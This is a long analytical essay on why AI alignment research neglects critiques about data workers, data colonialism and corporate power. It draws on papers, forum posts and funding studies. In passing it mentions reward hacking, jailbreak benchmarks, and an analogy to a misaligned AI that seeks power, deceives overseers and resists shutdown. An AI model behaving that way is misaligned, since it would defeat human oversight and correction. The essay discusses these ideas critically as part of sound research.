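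Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the dispute over AI companies. An alignment researcher could understand DAIR's complaint about exploited workers and still think it less urgent. Häggström had read Gebru and Torres closely enough to dispute their quotations, yet his essay's list of typical ethics concerns covers bias, misinformation, intellectual property, privacy and energy use, and omits data workers and corporate power. It is a short list of examples, so the omission may mean little, but it shows how someone can engage with AI ethics at length and still have a picture of the field that leaves out two of the three critiques.

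Häggström proposes that AI ethics and AI alignment unite against "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster with little regulation. Critics of AI companies would find that alliance difficult, because many alignment researchers work for the companies racing to develop AI. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorse safety ideals while racing ahead.

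### Which way does the causation run?

Disagreement over these critiques can't have originally split AI ethics from alignment research. AI ethics had its own conferences by 2018, before the dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper and five years before DAIR's reply. The labellers in Nairobi didn't start on OpenAI's text until late 2021. The disagreement may still have kept the two fields from coming together later.

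The separation more plausibly delayed the critiques than kept them out. Before 2023, a researcher who had trained in machine learning, worked with other safety researchers and read mostly their papers might never have come across a serious discussion of data work. If unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle, the publicity of 2023 should have led to more safety research on the subject. There is no count of safety papers on data work before and after the pause letter. The nearest measure is Silva's estimate of the share of safety abstracts that mention any harm to people, which hardly changed between 2020–22 and 2023–25. Papers take time and a single news story soon fades, but three years is long enough for some change to appear.

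The hostile tone of the quarrel may have made things worse, because an alignment researcher who agreed with DAIR about exploited workers would have had to side publicly with people who were attacking their colleagues. Bristow and colleagues warn of "pluralistic ignorance", in which people keep quiet because each believes that nobody else in their community shares their doubts. If that happened here, the division kept a critique out by deterring researchers who agreed with it from saying so. Nobody has surveyed alignment researchers to find out.

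The division and the neglect may also share a cause. According to Bristow and colleagues, one root difference between the camps is how likely they think AI is to escape human control. A student who thinks this likely will probably choose problems about controlling models, then find co-authors who work on the same problems. That student would end up with few ties to AI ethics and no paper on wages, even if neither caused the other. The same would be true of a student who prefers mathematics to interviews.

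Roytburg and Miller have made their code and filtered data public, so someone could test these possibilities by checking whether authors who began with safety papers wrote more about data work or corporate power after their first joint paper with an ethics researcher. If they were already writing more about these subjects before that paper, that would suggest their interest led to the contact.

The existing labels would bias the comparison, because the list of ethics keywords includes "labor rights", "digital colonialism" and "power asymmetry". An alignment researcher who used those terms to write about the rights of data workers would have a mixed record as a result. Anyone running the test would have to remove these terms first. Otherwise, the labels themselves would create a correlation between contact with ethics and interest in the critiques.

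### Joint venues

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. It held its second conference in 2026, and *Mind the Gap!* appeared in the proceedings that July. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Separate tracks could easily produce what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which one group works on fairness and the other on alignment. Roytburg and Miller would go further with joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together and that use reviewers from both fields.

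There is no evidence yet that IASEAI has increased alignment research on data work, data colonialism or the power of AI companies. Two conferences are too few to judge by, and nobody seems to have counted the relevant papers. More modestly, IASEAI has given researchers a place to publish work about the division itself.

More contact between the fields might do little to bring critiques of AI companies into alignment research if it follows current proposals. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that tests whether a model can resist jailbreaks and treat social groups fairly at the same time. They also want ethics researchers to use interpretability tools in their audits, and safety researchers to involve the public in deciding which human values a model should follow. These proposals would bring the fields closer, but they all concern the model rather than the company that made it.

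## Could method and subject matter explain the omission instead?

Most alignment researchers trained in machine learning, and the critiques are hard to turn into machine-learning problems. That may be why they left the critiques aside, and it has little to do with employers, funders or rival fields. It explains why the field readily took up complaints about bias but not those about data colonialism. It explains the neglect of data work less well, because pay is a number that researchers already know how to build into their models.

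### Problems that fit a benchmark

A machine-learning researcher usually needs something to optimise and a way to tell whether it has improved. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric for how well a model does a particular task. Social bias can be benchmarked because a researcher can write questions that give too little information for an answer, count how often a model falls back on a stereotype, and repeat the count on later models. A count like this could not show whether OpenAI owed anything to the people whose writing it used to train GPT-3.

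People can overlook a social question even when the answer is in the data. LaCroix and Luccioni give the example of a popular exercise in which programmers predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The most useful predictors are gender and fare, so a programmer can get an excellent score by exploiting class differences without asking why people with cheap tickets were more likely to drown.

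Roytburg and Miller describe how the same habit shaped AI safety. A founding paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned philosophical worries about advanced AI into five research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller also describe the Scoping Argument, their name for engineers' complaint about AI ethics that a demand for "justice" may be right but gives no guidance on what to change in a model's training.

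Alignment researchers simplify even the subject closest to their own work. Of the 94 papers on value alignment that Smart and colleagues read, 79% never defined "values", 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for them. One group, which hoped to align a superhuman AI researcher, wrote that there was "No need to solve human values" first. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works closely tied to learning from human preferences, so the percentages probably overstate how common these simplifications are across the field. Still, researchers who put off both wages and the definition of human values to get on with their work aren't singling out wages.

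The best evidence for this explanation comes from AI ethics, where Silva also found far more papers on fairness than on data work. Ethics researchers don't generally consider extinction the most important risk or depend on safety funders, but many of them are computer scientists, and there are metrics for fairness.

### The division of labour

Alignment researchers can argue that they aren't hiding anything by leaving out critiques of AI companies, just as cancer biologists aren't when they don't study hospital porters' pay. Someone trained in machine learning would probably write a poor study of Kenyan wages, and labour researchers have been producing good ones for years. AI safety is also a small field, and it could lose its focus if it took on every harm connected with AI.

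Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* includes a harsher version of this argument. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that people were deliberately confusing threats to civilisation with objections to whom an image generator depicts. His tone is scornful, but a term that covers every harm from AI is little help in setting priorities.

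The comparison with cancer biology has a weakness, though, because raters' judgements are themselves the data, while a porter's wages don't affect the tumour cells being studied. Raters are more like the patients who donate tissue, and cancer researchers are accountable for how they treat those patients and whether they consented. Some alignment researchers already accept this. NVIDIA's team, for example, discusses its paid annotators under the heading "Research with Human Subjects".

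Work on AI-enabled coups also counts against this defence. Political scientists and lawyers would seem better qualified to study coups, and there is no benchmark for a coup, yet AI safety researchers took up the subject.

### How a complaint about values became a method

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, turned the complaint that developers alone decide how chatbots behave into a training procedure. They started from Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic in which developers write a list of principles and a model uses them to choose between pairs of answers. Its choices then do some of the work that human ratings do in RLHF. Huang and colleagues let the public write the list:

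1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who hadn't heard of generative AI.
2. The participants proposed short rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's. They produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
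3. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
4. They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles.
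6. They trained one model on this list and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The score in the third step is

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group accepts it, but 0.49 if 98% of the first group and half of the second accept it. The cut-off was 0.723, so a large group couldn't simply outvote a small one.

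The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the public's model followed its constitution, which left later researchers a problem to work on. *C3AI* (2025) addresses how to write such principles and how to check whether a model follows each one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the process as more democratic but objects that it is still a kind of majority rule. The field can easily accommodate such objections, because another researcher can respond with a different voting formula.

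Complaints about who does the rating also led to technical work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review studies which found that language datasets disproportionately match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. One technical response, called jury learning, keeps the judgements of dissenting raters instead of merging all judgements into a majority verdict. It requires little more than a record of who gave which label.

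### Why data colonialism resists the same treatment

Suppose one of the 1,002 participants had written, "The company should pay the people whose writing it uses." The researchers would probably have removed it in the second step. They discarded "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a chatbot's constitution doesn't enable it to do that. If they had kept the rule about payment, the fifth step would have turned it into something like "Choose the response that most supports paying writers." The chatbot would then argue for paying writers, but they would still receive nothing.

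Something similar has already happened to complaints about colonialism. The Anthropic constitution that Huang and colleagues used for comparison had four principles about people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds, and all four were instructions to prefer answers that such people were unlikely to find harmful or offensive. Another principle was to respect the right to work, to rest and to have an adequate standard of living, but it applies to what the chatbot writes and places no duty on anyone who hires raters.

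The mathematics of training shows why this is hard to avoid. A language model first learns by reducing an error of this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *x*ₜ for the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in the training text. The error falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next. A sentence contributes the same amount to the error whether the company licensed it or scraped it without permission, so no adjustment of θ can make the scraping fair.

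Researchers can still study related problems. They can measure how often a model reproduces its training data, or train a model only on licensed text and see how much worse it performs. The second experiment would be useful to critics because it would show how much performance a company would lose by asking permission. But bargaining and the courts would still have to settle the price of a licence and the right to refuse one.

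Huang and colleagues noted that people whose data goes into a model have no meaningful say in the resulting system. They also wrote that their method didn't give the public a say in a company's organisation or governance, and that it might even distract from the importance of doing so. Because they raised these issues themselves, the omission looks like a judgement about scope rather than ignorance or silence. However, five of the seven authors did the work at Anthropic, and they could hardly have offered the public a vote on who should own the company.

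### Pay in the appendix

Alignment papers did mention data work, but mostly in disclosures about research ethics. For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 human preferences about conversations with text and images. In an appendix section titled "Fair and Ethical Labor", they report employing 30 full-time workers at an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, when Beijing's minimum wage was $3.66. The staff worked eight hours a day with weekends off, and a Peking University ethics board approved the project. Huang and colleagues disclosed pay only in a parenthesis, which says the raters who compared their models earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

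*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) doesn't state what its raters were paid. The NVIDIA team obtained ratings from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. The paper lists each country's share of the raters to a tenth of a percentage point, but on pay it gives only the vendors' policies. Scale AI takes account of skills and regional living costs, and Translated pays its active annotators at least their local minimum wage. The team also protected raters by filtering out potentially unsafe text before anyone rated it. Sama's labellers couldn't have had this protection, because their job was to read such text.

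Disclosures like these are better than nothing. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers they reviewed gave the number of raters, although their coders agreed on this item only 64% of the time. But a reader can't judge how fair the work was from a wage alone. Chen and colleagues reported paying roughly two and a half times the minimum wage, and Sama claimed to have offered four times the minimum, but both figures came from the side that was paying. Perrigo's payslips were more informative because they came from the project's own records, and he could compare them with what OpenAI paid Sama.

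The disclosures also cover only the people the project hired directly. Chen and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to help write the conversations, and took 72% of their starting examples from public datasets. The wage figures don't include the many other people who had labelled data for those models and datasets. Another 23% of the starting examples came from websites such as Pinterest and WikiHow. Chen and colleagues say they obtained this material legally, but that doesn't show that the people who made it agreed to its use or received anything for it.

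Other researchers treat managing raters as a technical problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) are both about designing checks and incentives that lead annotators to work carefully. A golden question is one whose right answer the employer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary tasks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators from their data reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

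This research weakens the idea that method kept data work out. A researcher with a model of how incentives affect raters' effort could also use it to ask what it would cost to pay everyone a living wage, or how much of the client's money reaches the worker. Instead, researchers usually ask how to get better labels. The mathematics doesn't require that choice, though it's the obvious one for someone whose job is to improve an AI model.

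### Do working conditions belong to the subject?

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They argued that limiting the dangers of advanced AI requires a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Smart and colleagues similarly describe an AI system as made up of technical parts, people and institutions. Both arguments are general, but they extend naturally to RLHF. If raters are part of the system, alignment researchers should understand the raters' working conditions.

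There is a statistical reason to think so too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, which reduces the number of truly independent judgements. In the simplest case the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. With 1,000 raters and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number is about 91.

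The usual quality checks can't detect this, because they look for disagreement. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the three most similar judgements of each pair of answers and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This is a sensible way to remove a careless rater, but if a whole team is exhausted in the same way, its members will agree and pass the check.

The NVIDIA data provide weak evidence that management can influence labels. Scale AI's workers often judged one answer clearly better than the other, while Translated's workers more often called the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its workers to give firmer verdicts, or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier. Scale AI's workers also gave firm verdicts on coding prompts, which came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, and this slightly favours the training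 explanation. This evidence falls far short of showing that low pay distorts a model's values.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several related questions as open, including how repetitive labelling changes a person's preferences and whether judgements made in a paid job carry over to ordinary users. Working conditions are therefore a recognised but neglected part of the subject. However, AI judges are replacing raters, whom some of the papers that Smart and colleagues read call unreliable, slow or too expensive. If raters are no longer needed, data quality will no longer be a reason to study their working conditions, although a company would still owe something to the people it had already underpaid.

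### Who rewards the method?

LaCroix and Luccioni note that designing tasks and measuring performance on them have been central to AI since the field began. AI companies and philanthropic funders didn't invent this method, so in that sense it is independent of them.

But the institutions help to keep it dominant. Companies hire people who can improve a model, and funders have often set the size of their grants to suit computational projects, so a sociologist of work has fewer ways to enter the field. Even Huang and colleagues' public process had to fit Anthropic's existing tools. They stopped at 95 ideas partly because the company's training algorithms were more likely to work on a constitution of familiar length and density.

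Bringing other kinds of researchers into alignment teams would help separate the two explanations. Labour sociologists who joined a team should start studying data work if training matters more, but should soon find reasons to study something else if the employer matters more. The closest case is that of the economists who left OpenAI in the dispute over publishing, though none is known to have proposed a study of data workers.

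## Do researchers outside the companies behave differently?

Some AI safety researchers outside the companies openly attack the companies, mostly for endangering the public, keeping secrets and gathering power. They rarely mention data work or the taking of data, and then only briefly. An IBM employee, by contrast, has written about exploited labellers and colonialism. AI ethics researchers have seldom studied data work either, and many have taken company money. These comparisons count against some simple versions of the institutional explanations, but they involve only a handful of people.

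### Independent critics

*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* (2024), by the computer scientist Stephen Casper, applies the field's concepts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alignment researchers worry that an AI system with slightly wrong incentives will pursue the wrong goals, seek power and deceive its overseers. Casper argues that the companies resemble such a system. They answer to investors and customers, lobby politicians and have staff sign non-disclosure agreements. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, staff and investors forced it to take him back, which Casper compares to an AI that resists being switched off.

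Casper mentions both the taking of data and the treatment of workers, each in part of a sentence. He writes that the companies keep secrets partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits over data. He also lists "OpenAI mistreating knowledge workers", which may refer to the Kenyan labellers, among incidents that the companies have failed to explain. Both times, he complains more about secrecy than about what the companies owe anyone.

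A Google DeepMind employee, who disclosed the conflict of interest, replied that many of the same charges would fit individual safety researchers and, taken literally, would condemn the whole alignment community. The employee added that one could reasonably criticise the companies for plenty of things. Casper answered that individual researchers don't have the companies' money or power, so their bad incentives do less damage.

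Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025) extended the criticism to the field itself. He argued that engineers have largely solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology, since reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the world is still in danger from nuclear war because of the people and institutions in control. He said AI safety concentrates on alignment anyway because the field is full of people trained to solve well-defined technical problems, and because the companies benefit if the public fears the AI instead of the firm that owns it. His argument centres on concentration of power and does not include data work.

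Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, disputed this picture in the comments. He said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races "all the time these days". Another commenter worked on technical safety because they could contribute most there, but gave almost all their donations to AI governance. So a researcher's papers can be a poor guide to what they care about. But "governance" in this exchange mostly meant preventing a disaster, so the exchange isn't evidence that these researchers were also concerned about labellers.

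None of this seems to have damaged Casper's career. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor page for a conference in Singapore, lists him as a doctoral student at MIT and a research resident at the UK AI Safety Institute. His fellowship came from the Future of Life Institute, so at least one funder concerned with catastrophe was willing to support someone who attacked the companies and doubted the value of more alignment research. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, later introduced him as an incoming assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School.

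In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, accuses alignment researchers of helping to build the technology they feared. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the web. Some staff justified it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. According to Ngo, the field came to accept almost any argument that building stronger models would help safety.

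Ngo's history covers RLHF at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in some detail, but mentions OpenAI's labellers only in a quotation about which model's answers they preferred. Ngo does make another social critique, that companies used training for "harmlessness" to impose political limits on what chatbots may say. This is also a complaint about how a model behaves, though from a different political direction than most complaints about bias.

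Ngo writes that the alignment community had an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and hardly criticised AI companies until recently. Ngo had once strongly downvoted a post on the subject, apparently out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. People who don't work at a company can still be afraid of losing its goodwill.

Ngo's case also comes close to the best test of employment's effect, which is to compare the same person before and after leaving a company. After leaving OpenAI, Ngo became far more willing to attack it, but over dishonesty and dangerous technology. If employment had been suppressing a concern for data workers, these attacks would have been a natural place for it to appear. But there is no sign that Ngo had such a concern, and OpenAI changed a great deal in those years, so leaving may not be what changed Ngo's mind.

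### A post that did mention data workers

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt (2024) told safety researchers not to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Remmelt coordinates AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Remmelt argues mainly on safety grounds that nobody can invent ways to contain these systems as fast as the companies make them more complex, that competition pushes safety staff into product work, and that a safety team helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

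Remmelt had written to 80,000 Hours the year before to complain that its job board advertised jobs at the companies. In the letter, Remmelt suggested that companies use alignment work to look responsible and so avoid stricter rules, such as a duty to document the copyrighted material in their training data.

Data workers come up only in the comments. Derek Shiller argued that safety staff could blow the whistle if a company became reckless. Remmelt replied with a list of practices that staff could expose straight away, including copying copyrighted and personal material and underpaying data workers in poorer countries. Remmelt wrote that exposing these practices would help turn society against the companies. Remmelt clearly considers the practices wrong, but in this argument exposing them is also a way to stop AI companies that safety researchers fear for other reasons.

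The post scored 42 points. Shiller's first objection and a reply from Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours each scored 38. Hilton said a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. 80,000 Hours removed two of the jobs Remmelt had complained about and restored missing links to its article on working at AI companies. The comment about data workers scored 2 points, and nobody replied to it. It appeared four days after the post, deep in a thread about careers, so few people may have read it.

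In March 2025 Remmelt posted a link to a map of 40 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Remmelt's forum profile shows that the post got 15 points and no comments. Remmelt has since left effective altruism over what the profile calls its "overreaches". A bare link seldom starts a discussion on any forum. Both cases look more like indifference than hostility, and neither shows that anyone tried to keep the subject out.

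*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, makes the tactical case for broader alliances more directly. More than 800 American community groups oppose local data centres because of water use, electricity bills and profits that go to distant shareholders. The post urges people worried about extinction to work with these groups, since allies can be useful without sharing one's beliefs. By this reasoning, labellers are probably less attractive allies, because those in Nairobi have much less power to delay a model than residents of Utah have to delay a data centre.

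### Employees who raised the critiques

Working for a company does not make these critiques impossible to write. Varshney works for IBM, and his paper on decolonial alignment gives more attention to labellers than any of the independent critics do. It describes people in poor communities who may be traumatised by giving the feedback that RLHF needs. It also says that the firms supplying this feedback make workers rate answers by the client's values, and may withhold pay from those who don't. The workers' own values are therefore excluded from a method that is supposed to teach a model human values.

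But the paper posed little risk to IBM. IBM belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that favours open models, while Varshney mainly targets companies that sell access to closed ones, and the paper criticises OpenAI and Anthropic by name. The remedy it proposes, more open models, fits IBM's commercial interests. Varshney might well have reached the same view at a university, but the case shows only that an employee can attack the practices of other companies.

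In a statement about personal background, Varshney also describes pressing IBM to add contract terms that stop suppliers of human feedback from exploiting workers, and says that IBM added them. Such a change does more for labellers than most papers could, but it would not appear in a count of publications.

DeepMind provides a second, more awkward case. All 23 people who wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* listed DeepMind as an affiliation, three of them alongside a university. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks, including discrimination, leaks of private data and greater inequality. They warned that a model might harm artists by producing close substitutes for their work without breaking copyright law. They also noted that only a few organisations had full access to the largest models, which made the models hard for outsiders to check.

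DeepMind researchers wrote their long list of social harms from language models between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. During that time Google, which has the same parent company, Alphabet, was parting with the two leaders of its ethics team after a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. The DeepMind researchers still cited that paper several times, so Alphabet's staff could evidently publish such a list even then.

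The list leaves out data work, however. Weidinger and colleagues covered only the risks of operating a language model and said they would not discuss harms from training one. They gave the working conditions of data annotators as an example of what they left out, and cited a book on such "ghost workers", so they knew the critique. They also excluded superintelligence and any risk that depended on abilities several years away, so they can't have left out annotators to make room for catastrophic risks.

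The paper covers only harms that arise once a model is in use, which has an odd result. It lists the possibility that language models might create low-paid jobs checking their output, a risk it says needs more analysis, but leaves out the low-paid data-labelling jobs that already existed, because that work came before the model was in use. The limit may simply have kept a very long paper manageable, since it also excluded most of the environmental impact of training. But it was also convenient for a company that trains models, and the paper alone can't show which reason mattered.

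The later study by Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found only sixteen papers on the abuse of data workers. Kasirzadeh now lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as affiliations on the paper, so someone with a company affiliation has helped to document the neglect.

### Company money in AI ethics

AI ethics researchers provide a different comparison because they have taken money from technology companies but don't share most of AI safety's other institutions. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the web pages and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI.

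Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Thirty-three of them gave enough information about their funding, and 19 of those (58%) had received company money. Depending on how many of the other 16 had also received some, the share among all 49 was between 39% and 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student fellowships, 32 of the 33 (97%) had some financial tie.

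The professors who wrote about ethics had received company money at the same rate as AI professors in general. Of the 83 AI professors at the four universities whose funding was known, 48 had received company money, which is also 58%. The two groups overlap, and a single paper was enough to count as working on ethics. The study therefore describes computer scientists at rich universities who sometimes write about ethics, and it doesn't cover the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who also publish at FAccT.

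Google sponsored FAccT itself in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it twice. The study also found that ten of 17 opinion articles on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with company ties. The 59% that Gnewuch and Ruas cite appears to come from this small sample.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding to the tobacco industry's. By 1986 the industry's research council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, many of them good science. Its lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and moved money from research on the effects of tobacco to research on the basic biology of cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla think company money may similarly encourage researchers to treat fairness as a mathematical problem. They don't claim that technology companies intend this. Outsiders learned the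 tobacco companies' intentions only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and no comparable documents exist for AI research.

In *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada (2020) complained that the field rarely took up the labour conditions behind the profits of the technology industry as a whole, not just those in labelling. Estrada added that much of the resistance to the companies was coming from their own workers, who kept organising despite well-known cases of retaliation. One would expect the opposite if employment were the main thing keeping people quiet. However, those workers weren't writing alignment papers, and organising a protest differs from choosing a research topic.

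Estrada's explanation is what the philosopher Charles Mills called ideal theory, the habit of reasoning about idealised people and institutions while neglecting actual exploitation. A computer scientist and a philosopher can easily agree that fairness is good and build a model of it together, but they would find it much harder to agree on what a particular company owes a particular group of workers. This is close to the explanation from method, but Estrada also points to money, asking "Why bite the hand that feeds us?" Estrada did not count papers, but Silva's later count of ethics papers suggests that the complaint was justified.

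### The groups side by side

The table collects these cases. Its entries on ranking describe which harms come first in the work discussed here, though people may rank them differently in private.

| Who | Employer | Funding | Harms that come first | Critiques raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | MIT; UK AI Safety Institute | Future of Life Institute fellowship | Catastrophe, mainly through bad institutions | Power at length; the taking of data and probably data work in passing |
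| Ngo | Formerly DeepMind and OpenAI | Not stated | Dangerous AI | Power |
| Remmelt | AI Safety Camp | Public appeals on Manifund | Catastrophe, with present harms as a reason to act now | The taking of data in a letter and a comment; data work in a comment |
| Varshney | IBM | IBM | Present harms | All three, aimed at makers of closed models |
| Weidinger and colleagues | DeepMind | DeepMind | Present and near-term harms | Inequality, privacy and harm to artists; data work explicitly excluded |
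| AI ethics professors in Abdalla and Abdalla | Four universities | Company money for 58% of those with known funding | Mostly present harms | Labour rarely, according to Estrada |

Casper and Remmelt didn't work at AI companies, so fear of dismissal can't explain why they gave data work so little space. They might have hoped for a company's goodwill later, but someone protecting a future job at OpenAI would be unlikely to compare the company to a misaligned superintelligence. Remmelt, at least, had also heard of the critique. Both probably thought other dangers were more important or more useful to write about.

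The employees' examples show that there is no absolute ban on social criticism from inside a company, but employees may still be cautious about criticizing their own employer. Varshney published a critique of other companies but took the complaint about IBM's suppliers to IBM. Weidinger and colleagues published a long list of harms but left out the one concerning the people who label data for companies like theirs. Nobody in the table has published a paper on how their current employer treats data workers, which is what the employment explanation would predict.

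Safety funders, a priority on extinction and isolation from AI ethics aren't necessary for a field to neglect data work, because AI ethics has none of them and neglects it too. Any of the three could still be a cause in AI safety, because two fields can leave out the same subject for different reasons. Both fields have company money and training in computer science, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The comparison does fit the small gap between company and university papers in how often they covered awkward risks (4% and 6%).

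### Why these cases can't measure an effect

One counterexample can disprove a claim that something never happens, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 independent researchers write about data work, but only 2 out of 1,000 company employees do. Someone who found one such author in each group might conclude that employment made no difference, even though the independent researchers were ten times as likely to write about data work.

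The absence of a topic from a few authors is just as hard to interpret. If independent safety researchers wrote about data work as rarely as the ethics researchers in Silva's count (1.4% of papers), the chance that three of them picked at random would all leave it out is

$$(1 - 0.014)^3 \approx 0.96$$

One would have to check about 50 researchers to have an even chance of finding one who wrote about labellers. Casper, Ngo and Remmelt were writing attacks on AI companies, so one might expect them to raise the subject more often than that. Nobody knows how much more often, so their near-silence is weak evidence.

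The cases are also far from a random sample. Like the public disputes at OpenAI and Google, they leave out employees who abandoned a paper, so they understate how much employment matters. They also leave out independent researchers whose papers on labellers' pay nobody read, so they understate how interested outsiders are.

A larger dataset would be of limited help. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled collection, so someone could add each author's employer and compare the groups. But if company staff wrote a tenth of the papers and were as likely as other researchers to write about data workers, there would still be a 19% chance that they wrote none of the sixteen papers on the subject. Finding no company papers among the sixteen would therefore be weak evidence that their employment had kept them from writing about it.
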